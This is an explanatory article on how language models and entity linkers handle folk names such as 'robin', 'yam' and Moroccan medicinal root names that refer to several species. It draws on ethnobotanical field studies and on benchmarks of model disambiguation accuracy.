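# How language models handle folk names that have several referents

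## Why one folk name can have several referents

Many plants, animals and foods have everyday names that mean different things to different people. For example, "robin" refers to different birds in Britain and the United States. The robin in Britain lays white eggs with fine brown freckles, according to Discover Wildlife's *How to identify birds' eggs*, while the American robin's eggs are sky blue or blue-green with no markings, according to All About Birds' *American Robin Life History*. Someone in either country who asks what a robin's eggs look like would be misinformed by the answer for the other country's bird, even though that answer is true of some robin.

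People now put questions like this to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that receives only the question, with no other context, has to deal with the fact that the name could mean either bird. People also confuse the two without AI. Bird Spot, a British birdwatching site, warns that people often attribute the American robin's blue eggs to the European robin. That mistake does little harm, but confusing medicinal plants can be more serious. Confusion over the Chinese herb name *fangji* has led to poisonings.

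A *folk name*, which biologists also call a common or vernacular name, is an everyday name for a kind of organism, food or thing. Its *referent* is the thing it names on a given occasion, so "robin" can have one referent in Leeds and another in Ohio. A *taxon* (plural *taxa*) is a named group in biological classification, such as a species or a genus (a group of closely related species). A *scientific name* is a taxon's formal Latin name. A species' scientific name has two parts, as in *Erithacus rubecula* for the European robin and *Turdus migratorius* for the American robin.

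Allkin (2014) explains in *Communicating safely & effectively using plant names* that botanists publish each new scientific name together with a preserved plant, the type specimen, which permanently fixes the name's meaning. The specimen does not determine where one species ends and the next begins, or which of several published names botanists currently accept. About 4 percent of plant names are also spelled the same as another name, and only the author's name after the Latin distinguishes them.

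No specimen fixes the meaning of a folk name, so disputes about it come down to opinion, as Allkin puts it. Someone answering a question about robins therefore usually has no authority to cite for calling the British robin the real one and the American robin a mistake.

### Homonyms, broad names and dialect words

"Robin" is a *homonym*, one name that people use for separate things. The European robin is an Old World flycatcher. The American robin is a much bigger bird, a thrush closely related to the European blackbird. English speakers called it a robin because its orange-red breast looked familiar. Australia has red-breasted "robins" from yet another family. People in each country call their own bird simply "robin". For example, *Robin (Erithacus rubecula)*, Jones's page on the website of the Natural History Museum in London, uses "robin" alone as its heading and gives "European robin"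 as the alternative.

Even neighbouring countries can use the same name for different plants. In England, "bluebell" means the woodland flower *Hyacinthoides non-scripta*, but in Scotland it often means *Campanula rotundifolia*, which the English call a harebell. Bob Allkin, who runs a plant-names programme at the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, uses this example in Botany One's *Interview with Bob Allkin about Name Games* to argue that nobody can tell people their common name is wrong. The article also gives the example of three friends who say "mayflower" and each think of a different plant.

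The most awkward homonyms may be a pair from India. In the north and west, *brahmi* generally means *Centella asiatica* and *mandukaparni* means *Bacopa monnieri*. In Kerala, Allkin reports, people use the two names the other way round, so even saying "brahmi, not mandukaparni" doesn't make clear which plant is meant.

A *broad name* covers a whole group of species. "Duck" covers mallards, teals, eiders and dozens of others. They share a name because they are similar and most people usually have no reason to tell them apart. But they differ in many ways that someone might ask about. For instance, mallards usually nest on the ground, while wood ducks nest in tree holes.

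The difference between a homonym and a broad name affects how to answer a question. Someone who asks about a robin's eggs nearly always has one bird in mind and knows roughly which, so an answer can be right or wrong. But someone who asks "Where do ducks nest?" may not have a particular species in mind. A reply that describes only the mallard is then incomplete rather than wrong, and asking "Which duck do you mean?" makes little sense if the person meant ducks in general.

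Context can narrow a broad name, though. If someone writes that a duck has laid eggs under the hedge and asks when they will hatch, "duck" refers to one bird of one species. The person may well not know which species, so it makes more sense to ask what the bird looks like than to ask what species it is.

Some names fall between the two cases. Allkin told Botany One that products with "ginseng" in their names come from more than 26 plants, which differ in their chemistry and uses. The name seems broad, but someone who asks about the side effects of the ginseng in their cupboard means one product, and the answer may depend on which plant it contains.

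The meaning of other folk names depends on the speaker's dialect. To a Nigerian cook or a botanist, a yam is a starchy tuber of the genus *Dioscorea*. To many Americans it is an orange-fleshed sweet potato, *Ipomoea batatas*, which belongs to a different plant family. Strictly speaking, "yam" is a homonym too, but the speaker's location helps much less in interpreting it than in interpreting "robin". An American robin hardly ever turns up in a British garden, whereas a shop in Houston may sell both tubers, and a customer who grew up in Lagos may use the word differently from the shopkeeper.

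One species having many names is a different problem. "Cougar", "puma" and "mountain lion" all refer to the same cat. A species can also have several scientific names. Allkin told Botany One that a doctoral student had gathered 27,000 scientific names for medicinal plants used in Indonesia, which the Kew team reduced to about 6,500 species by removing duplicates, misspellings and synonyms. Having many names for one species makes information hard to find, since a search under one name misses what people wrote under the others. But it doesn't create a choice between referents, so there is no need to ask a user who writes "puma" whether they mean the cougar.

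### How often field researchers find shared names

Ethnobotanists, who study how people use plants, often find several plants sharing one name, and some have published counts. These counts are direct evidence about folk names, but they cover mostly medicinal plants, not the full range of things that have common names.

The clearest example of broad names comes from southern Turkey. Emre, Dogan and colleagues (2021), in *An Ethnobotanical Study of Medicinal Plants in Mersin (Turkey)*, interviewed 338 people in 91 villages and identified 93 medicinal taxa. They list ten local names that each cover two to four taxa, always within a single genus. Together the ten names cover 22 of the 93 taxa, nearly a quarter. This is an undercount, because the main table of plants includes shared names missing from the list, such as *karahan* for two species of rockrose.

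*Kantaron*, the broadest of the ten names, covers four species of *Hypericum*, the genus of St John's wort. Villagers put an oil made from any of the four on wounds, but only *Hypericum perforatum* is also recorded as a treatment for stomach trouble, haemorrhoids and rheumatism. The species therefore matters when someone asks about kantaron for stomach trouble, but not when they ask whether people in Mersin treat wounds with it.

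Mersin also has at least one true homonym. Emre and colleagues recorded *agu* for both a wild arum and oleander, which are unrelated. People there boil and eat the arum's leaves, but oleander is poisonous. A map of regions would not help distinguish the two meanings, since both occur in one province.

Agreement between researchers is another way to get at the problem. Solazzo, Moretti and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Ethnoveterinary Medicine (EVM) along the Transhumance Routes in Southwestern Angola*, interviewed 434 herders about the plants they give to sick animals, and recorded 149 folk names for 89 taxa. They then looked for the names in an earlier published list:

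| What the earlier list had | Share of the folk names |
|---|---|
| The same name for the same species | 54% |
| The name in a slightly different spelling | 13% |
| The name for different species | 3% |
| No such name | 30% |

Outright contradictions were therefore rare, and previously unrecorded names were a bigger problem. But the 3 percent figure probably understates the disagreement. Some names referred to one species in the new study and two or more in the earlier list. For example, *onambumbu* referred to one species of *Croton* in the new study and two in the earlier list. Solazzo and colleagues also compared their data with two other datasets that shared 18 species with theirs, and only nine folk names consistently matched those species. Their informants used the Umbundu name *ongombe* for one tree, while the earlier list gave it to three other plants, none of them in that tree's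 family. Some of the disagreement is just noise from fieldwork, since different interviewers recorded a single Nyaneka name in five spellings.

Both of those studies relied on people to match plants to names. In *Molecular Identification of Commercialized Medicinal Plants in Southern Morocco*, Kool, de Boer and colleagues (2012) used DNA instead. They bought 111 samples of medicinal roots from ten herbalists in Marrakech and noted the name each seller gave. They looked up the species expected for each name in the standard Moroccan pharmacopoeia, a reference book of remedies. Then they sequenced short stretches of DNA from the roots and compared them with sequences from known plants.

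Usable DNA came from 83 samples. Fifteen of those, or 18 percent, were not the species listed in the pharmacopoeia, and some were from a different plant family. The method could identify the species of only about half the samples, so it may have missed some swaps between close relatives.

The 18 percent includes both names that cover several plants and sellers who supply the wrong plant, by accident or to save money, and possibly other causes, so it isn't a rate of ambiguous names. Kool and colleagues tried to separate the two, attributing 19 samples, from five products, to names that cover a group of species and judging that eight more, from six products, were probably substitutes or errors.

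Even with DNA, it is hard to tell deliberate deception from a difference in how people use a name. Kool and colleagues found that a sample called *bukbuka*, which in the pharmacopoeia means the very toxic autumn crocus, was the root of a harmless *Bunium*, and they suspected deliberate deception. A year later, for *Botanical identification of medicinal roots collected and traded in Morocco*, Ouarghidi, Martin and colleagues (2013) went out with the people who dig up the roots and found that the plant called *bekbouka*, a variant of the same name, was also a *Bunium*. The seller may have been using the word as the collectors do.

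That second team identified plants for 39 of the 67 names that herbalists had listed, then compared its identifications with three much-cited reference works. In 37 percent of comparisons, the plant matched none of the species that the books give for the name. Ouarghidi and colleagues note that the books cite no preserved specimens, so nobody can check whether a book is wrong or whether people in another part of Morocco use the name for another plant. This matters for language models, which learn most of what they know from text, because the written record connecting folk names to species is unreliable in places.

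The worst figures come from a follow-up by de Boer, Ouarghidi and colleagues (2014), *DNA Barcoding Reveals Limited Accuracy of Identifications Based on Folk Taxonomy*. They sequenced 47 samples of four root products, and only two samples matched a species that earlier sources had led them to expect. They had picked those products because substitution was already known to be frequent, so the result shows how unreliable a folk name can be but is weak evidence about a typical one.

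Their interviews also show that people who use one name for several plants are not necessarily confused. Herbalists sort roots that share a name into *mezyana*, the true remedy, and *soulouk*, a substitute. For the product *amssekhsser*, these labels matched the species fairly well. About 85 percent of the *mezyana* roots were one species, a wild relative of the carrot, and 75 percent of the *soulouk* roots were a species from another genus. For another product, *tiguendizt*, the labels hardly helped to distinguish species, because most roots of both grades were the same species.

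A few extra words in a record are sometimes enough to show which plant a folk name refers to. In *The Appeal of Ethnobotanical Folklore Records*, Sõukand and Kalle (2022) studied old notes on folk medicine from three Estonian parishes, and the informants could no longer be asked what they meant. In the 19th century, *verihein* ("blood herb") could mean silverweed or yarrow. A note from 1889 describes leaves like those of an ash tree and little yellow flowers, which points to silverweed. Other notes had no such detail, and Sõukand and Kalle left fifteen local names unidentified rather than guess.

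### Five ways to respond

A language model can respond to an ambiguous folk name in five ways, and the question about the robin's eggs can illustrate all of them.

The model can make a *silent pick*, answering about one referent without saying that it chose. An example is "A robin's eggs are bright blue." This is the quickest good answer if the user meant the American bird, but a user who meant another robin gets no warning.

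A *stated assumption* also covers one referent but tells the user which one the model assumes, as in "Assuming you mean the American robin, they are blue." This adds five or six words and lets a British reader who meant the European robin correct the model. A stated assumption can be hard to tell from a silent pick. An answer that uses the phrase "the American robin's eggs" without comment names the bird, but a reader who doesn't know of another robin might not notice that there was a choice.

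*Listing the readings* means that the model covers several referents and labels each. For example, it might say that American robin eggs are blue and European robin eggs are white with brown freckles. The answer is short for two birds but long for 26 ginsengs. For a broad name, listing is often the natural answer because the person may have wanted the whole group.

A model asks a *clarifying question* to find out which referent the user means. It can ask directly, "Do you mean the European or the American robin?", but "Where did you see the nest?" can also identify the bird and works for people who don't know there are two. The user has to write another message before getting any answer.

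The remaining possibility is *abstention*, where the model withholds an answer because the question is unclear, it does not know the answer, or answering would be unsafe. Abstaining would be absurd for a question about a robin's eggs, but it is easier to defend when someone asks how much to take of a dried root labeled with a folk name.

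## How a system chooses one referent: context and popularity

Before a model can state an assumption or list the readings of a folk name, it has to work out what the name could refer to and how likely each possibility is. Computer scientists have long studied a version of this problem called *entity linking*, matching a name in a text to one entry in a database or encyclopedia. They have worked much more with people, companies and places than with species, so their results apply to names like "robin" and "yam" only by analogy.

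### The steps of entity linking

A linker (a program that does entity linking) first finds the names in a text, then works out what each one refers to. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, give the example "Mercury completes an orbit in 88 days". The linker has to find the word "Mercury" and then work out that it means the planet, not the chemical element or the singer. Researchers often mark the name in advance so they can test the second step alone.

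The linker then runs a fast search to shortlist ten to thirty candidates, because Wikipedia has millions of articles, too many to compare closely with every name. Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, tried three kinds of search, each returning 16 candidates: Wikipedia's own search function, a standard formula for matching keywords, and a trained neural network. The network turns the text and each entry into lists of numbers and picks the entries whose numbers are closest to the text's.

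If the right entry isn't on the shortlist, no later step can recover it. Searching by similarity can also produce odd shortlists. In *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026) used one such network to search for descriptions of Australia, and it ranked Austria and the New Zealand city of Nelson above every major Australian city. The search found the right part of the world more often when they made it follow a gazetteer, a directory that records which places lie inside which, but this helped much less with finding the exact place.

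Next, the linker scores the candidates. Haffoudhi and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, which needs the least computation, a language model reads the text alongside one candidate's description at a time, and the program measures how strongly the model favours "yes, this matches" and "no". If these strengths are *y* and *n*, the score is 1/(1 + e^−(*y* − *n*)), which is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 1 as *y* increases relative to *n*. In the second, the model sees the ten best candidates as a numbered list and picks a number, so it can compare them with each other. In the third, the model also writes out its reasoning before it picks. It does this ten times, and the linker uses the most frequent pick.

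Finally, the linker returns the best candidate or "no match". "No match" is the right output when the database has no entry for the thing, or when the search missed the entry. Many linkers lack this option and always return a candidate.

### Weighing a name against its context

A standard rule of probability shows how a name and its context should combine:

P(referent | name, context) ∝ P(referent | name) × P(context | referent)

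The first term on the right is the *prior*, how likely each referent is given only the name. The second is the *likelihood*, how probable this context would be if the name had that referent. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the products so that they add up to 1. The results are the *posteriors*, how likely each referent is given both the name and the context.

Suppose someone asks about a robin "in my garden in Leeds". All the numbers in this table are invented:

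| Referent | Prior | Likelihood of "in my garden in Leeds" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American robin | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.0140 | 0.09 |
| European robin | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.1500 | 0.91 |
| Another robin | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

The prior favours the American robin by 2.8 to 1, but the context favours the European robin by 30 to 1, so the European robin is about 11 times as likely. Only the ratios between the three likelihoods affect this result, and dividing them all by a thousand would give the same posteriors. It therefore doesn't matter that 0.60 is far too high a likelihood, given that hardly anyone who asks about European robins mentions Leeds.

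Without the garden, the question is just "What colour are a robin's eggs?" All robins lay eggs, so the question is about equally probable whichever bird the person means, and the posteriors equal the priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A system that always picks the most probable referent would answer every such question as if it were about the American robin, and would be wrong for three users in ten.

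The rule also shows why obscure referents are hard to select. The system chooses the European robin over the American one only if context favours it by more than 2.8 to 1. For an Australian robin with a prior of 0.05, the ratio has to be more than 14 to 1, and for a referent with a prior of 1 in 1,000, a strong hint is not enough.

The formula simplifies by assuming that the name and the context are independent once the referent is fixed, which isn't quite right for folk names. Someone in Leeds who meant the American bird would probably write "American robin", so a plain "robin" from Leeds is stronger evidence for the European bird than the table suggests.

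Language models don't run this calculation explicitly, but it helps describe how they go wrong. A system's prior may not match what its users usually mean, for instance because it reflects how much text exists about each bird. The system may also give too little weight to the context. Most published tests measure this second problem, because their designers include enough context to identify the bird.

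### Popular and obscure bearers of a name

An influential early test of this kind covered retrievers, the programs that fetch documents for a question. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) built AmbER sets, each containing things that share a name and questions about them. The thing whose Wikipedia page had the most views in October 2019 is the "head" of the set, and the others are the "tail".

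Chen and colleagues tested retrievers on a set of questions about people called Abe Lincoln, including the president and a trombonist. A retriever that finds the president's page for a question about the president may just be returning the most famous Lincoln every time, so they also used questions about the trombonist, such as "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" For that question, one system, BLINK, ranked the president's page first and the trombonist's sixth, behind the pages for John Wilkes Booth and Nebraska.

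The more than 7,000 AmbER sets yielded about 80,000 queries, each based on a fact that fits only one bearer of the name. This rules out "Where was Abe Lincoln born?", because every person called Abe Lincoln has a birthplace. It would also rule out the question about the robin's eggs. AmbER sets therefore test systems on questions that identify the referent, which ordinary questions about folk names often don't do.

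All four retrievers did better on the famous bearers of a name. On questions about people, the most accurate retriever, Bootleg, put the right page first 77 percent of the time for the best-known bearer and 59 percent for the rest. A simple word-matching method scored 28 and 7 percent. The gap in accuracy tended to grow with the gap in popularity between two bearers.

Some of those failures could have come from poor searching in general, so Chen and colleagues also counted how often a retriever ranked a wrong namesake's page above the right page. On the same questions, Bootleg made this error 4 percent of the time when the right answer was the famous bearer of the name and 29 percent of the time when it wasn't.

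Seven volunteers looked at about 120 of the questions, each with three pages about things of the same name. They picked the right page every time for questions about people and 98 percent of the time for questions about other things. The best retrievers scored 80 and 74 percent, respectively, on the same choices. The questions therefore contained enough information to pick the right page, but the retrievers failed to use it.

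Popularity can influence the choice without any learned preference. The word-matching method has no training that could teach it to prefer presidents to trombonists, but it also favoured the famous bearers of a name. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular things have longer Wikipedia pages, which repeat the relevant words more often. A retriever searching for "robin" could favour the bird with the longer article for the same reason, but they didn't test this. Their sets contain people, businesses, cities, films, books and music, but no organisms. The examples for "Apple" are a company, a band and a film, not the fruit.

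In the same year, *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021) introduced ShadowLink, a test of "overshadowed" entities, whose names also belong to something better known. All the linkers it evaluated relied on their priors and did much worse on overshadowed entities than on common ones.

### Linkers built on language models

Linkers have improved since 2021, largely because a language model now often makes the final choice. Polat and colleagues compared a strong trained linker, which picks the entry with the closest numerical representation, with a two-step system in which a language model chooses from a shortlist. Their best combination used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and raised the average F1 score (roughly the percentage of correct links) over nine datasets from 82.3 to 88.5.

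ShadowLink was among the datasets, and its three parts make it possible to separate being obscure from being overshadowed:

| System | Popular bearer of a shared name | Overshadowed bearer | Obscure thing with a distinctive name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linker alone | 65.9 | 66.3 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Wikipedia search | 79.6 | 59.7 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, keyword search | 86.8 | 74.8 | 97.8 |
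| GPT-5.4-mini, trained linker's shortlist | 84.8 | 83.8 | 97.8 |

The last column suggests that obscurity alone does little harm if nothing else shares the name. By analogy, a model might do well with a rare plant with a unique folk name, but badly with a slightly better-known plant that shares its name with a common garden flower.

The results for overshadowed bearers depend heavily on the shortlist. Wikipedia's search put the right entry among its 16 candidates for 94 percent of the popular bearers but only 83 percent of the overshadowed ones. The trained linker's shortlist included the right entry for 95 percent of the overshadowed bearers, and with that shortlist GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well on them as on popular ones. Much of a language model's apparent preference for famous things can therefore come from the search that supplies its candidates.

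Polat and colleagues read 30 cases in which their systems disagreed, and found several where the right entry was on every shortlist but the model still chose wrongly. In reports of football matches, "England" meant the national team, yet the model kept choosing the country. The context strongly favoured the team, but the prior for the country outweighed it.

Models still often fail to return "no match" when they should. With the keyword search, the right entry was missing from the shortlist in about one case in ten. GPT-5.4-mini returned "no match" in 45 percent of those cases and picked a wrong entry in the rest. For the other models and searches that Polat and colleagues tried, the rate of correct "no match" answers ranged from 8 to 56 percent. This would matter a lot for folk names, because reference lists can lack many of them, as Solazzo and colleagues found in Angola. These results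 suggest that a linker would often return the wrong plant for a missing name instead of "no match".

Much smaller models do worse on shared names. Haffoudhi and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), small enough to run on large amounts of text without much computing power. On ShadowLink, these models got about 41 to 50 percent of the overshadowed names right, compared with 97 percent of the obscure names that nothing else shared. Polat and colleagues used different shortlists, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but the contrast between the two kinds of name is similar.

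Writing out the reasoning helped these small models mainly where the name was misleading. Among the largest of them, the best reasoning model scored 49.6 on overshadowed names, against 44.1 for the method that scores candidates one at a time. But averaged over all nine datasets, reasoning was slightly worse and used far more compute. It was more useful on subjects the models had not trained on, with the biggest gains on names that matched several entries exactly except for a label in the title, such as "(film)" or "(song)". The name "robin" poses the same problem, because its spelling is the same for every referent and only the descriptions can distinguish them.

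A linker can use a large language model only for difficult names, since most names don't need one. The system in *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (Li, Galimov and colleagues, 2025) sorts names into easy and hard before linking them. It measures how similar each candidate's description is to the context, to the name and to the other candidates, and adds a confidence score from a small language model. If one candidate stands out, a fast conventional linker handles the name. If not, a larger language model reasons through 30 candidates and can answer that none fits.

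One hard case is the sentence "Target fell 1.52 or 3 percent to 48.77", followed by news of two other retailers' shares. The candidates include an American retailer, its Canadian subsidiary, an Australian chain, a television series and the molecule that a drug acts on. The model picked the American retailer because of the share price and the mention of other retailers. In each of six datasets, the fast linker handled between half and two-thirds of the names, which at least roughly halved the text the language model had to process. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of using the language model for every name.

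Those datasets consist of English news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) gave models pictures and text in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese, and had them name the matching English Wikipedia article. Their best system, an 8-billion-parameter model that alternates between searching and reasoning, was right 87.9 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 57.5 percent for the 5 percent of things with the fewest page views.

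They argue that page views alone miss many of the difficult cases. Something can be famous in one region but have few articles in other languages or few links to other entries. They measured rarity in 15 ways, and the rarest 5 percent by one measure overlapped with the rarest 5 percent by another by only 37 percent on average. The previous best system lost at least 15 points on each group. A local food plant could easily have few such articles or links, since millions of people might eat it without anyone writing much about it in English.

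Reasoning alone made no significant difference on rare things, presumably because a model can't work out a fact it never learned. Searching alone helped with rare things but sometimes made the model worse on common ones by returning distracting results. The two worked best together.

In 72 percent of the best system's errors, the search never found the right article. In another 23.5 percent, the search found it but the model rejected it. In one error, the Indonesian mention "Kinabalu" referred to a parliamentary constituency in Malaysia. The search ranked the city of Kota Kinabalu first and the constituency ninth, and the model chose the city. Overshadowing still causes errors with rare things, but more often the search fails to find them.

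### Place names in local news

Like folk names, many place names repeat from region to region, and local people rarely say which place they mean. A newspaper reporter in Connecticut can write "Lebanon" and expect readers to think of the nearby town.

Welscher, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Ask an LLM?*, tested nine openly available models, with 3 to 42 billion parameters, on 4,381 place names from local news articles. The models read each article with one name marked and, without a shortlist of possible places, filled in the country, the state or province, and the county or district. The best F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.99 for countries, 0.92 for states and 0.87 for counties.

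The largest model was the least accurate at all three levels, scoring only 0.75 even for countries, while a model from the same company with a third as many parameters was the most accurate overall. About three-quarters of the places were in North America, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle local news from Nigeria or India.

Gori, a municipality in the country of Georgia, had the highest miss rate, at about 90 percent. Welscher and colleagues suggest that the models confused the country with the US state, which would be an example of a model choosing a popular namesake, but their scoring rules make this doubtful. A place counts as missed when the model leaves the field blank, and a model that had placed Gori in the American South would more likely have filled in the wrong county. The models also missed Jerusalem and Gaza more than 80 percent of the time at the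 same administrative level, and they probably didn't confuse either with an American namesake. Disputed or unfamiliar administrative boundaries may explain these misses better.

### Chat models without a database

Unless the product runs a search first, a chat model asked about a robin goes straight from the question to an answer. It usually produces no shortlist, visible score or "no match" output. The choice of referent happens somewhere inside the network, so researchers have to infer it from what the model writes.

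*To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 49 names that can each mean a company or something else. Seven are animals, including jaguar, puma and lynx, and six are fruits, including apple, mango and kiwi. The rest are mythical figures, people, places and abstract words such as "harmony". The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were current at the time, so the exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

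The researchers first confirmed, with prompts such as "Tell me about fruit Apple", that the models knew both meanings of all 49 names. To find each model's *preferred reading*, the one it assumes when the context doesn't make the meaning clear, they gave it a list of names to group by what they had in common. All six models treated the animal names as animals and the fruit names as fruits, but read the names of people and places as companies.

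In their main test, Sedova and colleagues asked models for a fact that belongs to one meaning of a name, such as the founding year of Apple or the colour of Apple. They checked only whether the model answered about the right kind of thing, not whether the fact was true. On average, the models chose the right meaning 85.4 percent of the time when it was the preferred one and 74.5 percent when it was not. Adding a label, as in "the founding year of company Apple", raised these figures to 99.0 and 85.1 percent.

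The models sometimes chose the wrong referent. When asked for the gender of Amazon, meaning the mythical warrior, the model Mixtral replied that Amazon.com is a company and has no gender. When asked for Boeing's date of birth, none of the models took Boeing to be a person.

Popularity explains much of the pattern. Amazon's company page on Wikipedia had more than 38 million views and Nike's had 18 million, and no model gave the mythological answer for either name unless the prompt included a label. Boeing the company was about one and a half times as popular as its founder. For Disney, Tesla and Versace, the person's page is more popular, and the models tended to answer correctly about the person.

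Wikipedia page views only approximate what a model has learned, since models train on text and not on traffic. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) supports using them anyway, because it measured how much training text mentions each thing and found that the totals correlated strongly with Wikipedia popularity. When two OLMo models judged how popular things were, their judgments matched the amount of training text more closely than they matched Wikipedia popularity. If that holds for folk names, one could roughly guess a model's prior for "robin" by comparing how much has been written about each bird.

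Sedova and colleagues always contrast a company with something else, never one species with another. In their test, "kiwi" can mean the fruit or a company, but not the bird. A founding year rules out the fruit, so the context is nearly always enough to identify the referent if the model uses it. Some items are less clear, since a jaguar's speed could be that of a car, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their properties may be ambiguous. The models in the test made mistakes despite having these clues. Ordinary questions about a folk name often provide none. Most things that people ask about a robin, such as what it eats or when it nests, apply equally well to both birds, so the model can only rely on its prior.

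No one seems to have repeated the test on newer models, but other recent work suggests that popularity still influences their answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions and varied how famous the wrong options were. Accuracy varied widely, even though the questions stayed the same. In one case, a model chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois instead of the correct answer, Marie de' Medici. When the wrong options were chosen to be tempting, the more popular the option a model picked, the less likely it was to be right, with a correlation of −0.89. The options had different names, so the study tested the effect of fame in general, not of shared names. Still, it suggests that a model can lean towards the better-known of two species even when the user has given it enough information to tell them apart.

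*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) describes a "default entity trap", which is the closest recent parallel to the robin problem. Models tended to assume the globally dominant meaning, such as the American version of something over the British one or a film over a radio programme, even when the user had made clear that they meant the other. The finding comes from a review of unsatisfactory answers, so it shows that the mistake recurs but not how common it is. A British user who mentions Leeds may therefore still sometimes get an answer about the wrong bird.

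## How well models match folk names to species

Several studies have given models the names of organisms and checked which species the models chose. These studies provide direct evidence about folk names, unlike the tests with companies and people. But most of them count only one species per name as correct, so they measure how often a model finds the expected species, not whether it recognizes that a name has several referents.

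### German animal names from 1845

In 1845 the Bavarian government sent its 119 forestry offices a survey about 44 kinds of animal, using the German names of the time. Researchers have since matched those names by hand to modern species. *Trap of Time* (Fillies, Karam and colleagues, early 2025) reports how well GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, could do the same.

The prompt gave GPT-4o one name at a time. It told the model that it was a biodiversity expert who had found this "species" in a text, and that it should answer with only the scientific name. A second version added that the text was an old Bavarian one from 1845. Other prompts asked for the modern English name. Two people judged the answers:

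| Task | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific name, no context | 84% | – | 16% |
| Scientific name, with date and place | 91% | – | 9% |
| English name, no context | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| English name, with date and place | 68% | 27% | 5% |

With only 44 names, the rise from 84 to 91 percent means three more right answers.

Giving the date and place helped with some names that have changed their meaning or look like another word. *Steinkrähe* ("stone crow") was an old name for the Alpine chough. GPT-4o identified it as the jackdaw without the date and place, and as the chough with them. Without them, it also translated *Trappe*, a bustard, as "Truffle" and gave no scientific name. When given the date and place, it correctly identified the great bustard.

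However, GPT-4o gave two different birds for *Steinkrähe* in the same text, depending on whether the prompt asked for the Latin or the English name. Asked for the English name, with the same date and place, it answered "Hooded Crow".

The context also turned two right answers into wrong ones. For *Schneehuhn* ("snow hen"), the answer changed from the rock ptarmigan to the willow grouse, although only the ptarmigan lives in the Alps. For *Schnepfe*, which can mean a woodcock or a snipe, it changed from the woodcock to the common snipe. The survey listed the common snipe separately as *Bekassine*, so someone reading the whole list could have guessed that *Schnepfe* meant the woodcock, but GPT-4o received each name on its own.

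The clearest example of a broad name in the survey is *Enten*, "ducks". The researchers who matched the names by hand assigned it to the class of birds without choosing a species. Without context, GPT-4o gave *Anas*, the genus of the mallard and some other ducks. When given the context, it narrowed this to *Anas platyrhynchos*, the mallard. Fillies and colleagues count the mallard answer as wrong because no single species is right, but they see it as an informed guess, since the mallard is the most common duck in Bavaria.

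That interpretation may be too generous. The mallard is probably also the best-known duck in the world, so a model that ignored Bavaria and picked the best-known duck would have given the same answer. The willow grouse is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o reliably used its information about where birds live. The added context also didn't suggest that the writer meant one species. *Anas* is too narrow as well, because it leaves out eiders and pochards, but it at least shows that the name covers more than one kind of duck.

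A model can pick one species without mentioning the others partly because of the answer format, even if it would have handled the name sensibly in another format. In this test, the prompt called every name a species and allowed only a scientific name in reply, so the model could not list the possible meanings or ask a question. When asked to translate the name into English, GPT-4o answered "Ducks", which is as broad as the original.

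Fillies and colleagues also report that some errors did not recur in further trials, so the examples show mistakes that GPT-4o can make but does not always make.

Later in 2025, Fillies, Teich and colleagues compared GPT-4o with versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 in *Historic to FAIR*. They identified five difficulties with old names, including names whose meanings later narrowed or broadened. GPT-4o was the most accurate on four of the five. The study also reports success rates of 92 percent for finding common names in a text and 98 percent for finding scientific ones, but finding a name is easier than working out what it refers to.

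### Adding a model to a database lookup

A program can look up folk names in a database first and pass only those it can't find to a language model. Teich, Escobari and Rehbein (2026) tested this approach in *Utilizing large language models to construct a dataset of Württemberg’s 19th-century fauna*. They used descriptions, published between 1824 and 1886, of the 64 districts of Württemberg, a kingdom next to Bavaria.

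The researchers wanted to link each animal in these books to its entry in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database of species. GBIF searches for folk names as plain text, so a query for *Bär* ("bear") can also return species described by a botanist called Johannes Bär. They instead downloaded a list of about 12,500 German names and added more synonyms from GBIF. If a name wasn't on the list, they gave a language model the name and the surrounding passage and asked for the modern scientific name.

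To score the system, an expert tried to work out the right answers for 300 randomly chosen cases but could not settle 27. On the other 273, the lookup alone answered 61 percent, and 92 percent of those answers were right. Adding a language model produced an answer for every case, but accuracy fell to 83 percent with the best model, Llama 3.1.

The two accuracy figures are hard to compare because the first leaves out the cases that the lookup didn't answer. The same results look different when converted into answers per 100 cases:

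| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup alone | 56 | 5 | 39 |
| Lookup, then Llama 3.1 | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| Lookup, then GPT-4o | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Lookup, then Gemma 2 | 77 | 23 | 0 |

Of the 39 cases that the lookup missed, Llama 3.1 therefore got about 27 right and 12 wrong. This is better than leaving all 39 blank only if naming a wrong species does less than about 2.2 times as much harm as naming the right one does good.

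Teich and colleagues note that the model always returned at least a plausible name. Its perfect response rate therefore doesn't measure its accuracy. When the lookup finds nothing, the user learns that the name may be obsolete, rare or missing from the database. In these cases the model instead gives a scientific name that looks as trustworthy as any other, though it was right only about 69 percent of the time on these difficult names. Teich and colleagues therefore also published the lookup results separately, for users who prefer gaps to errors.

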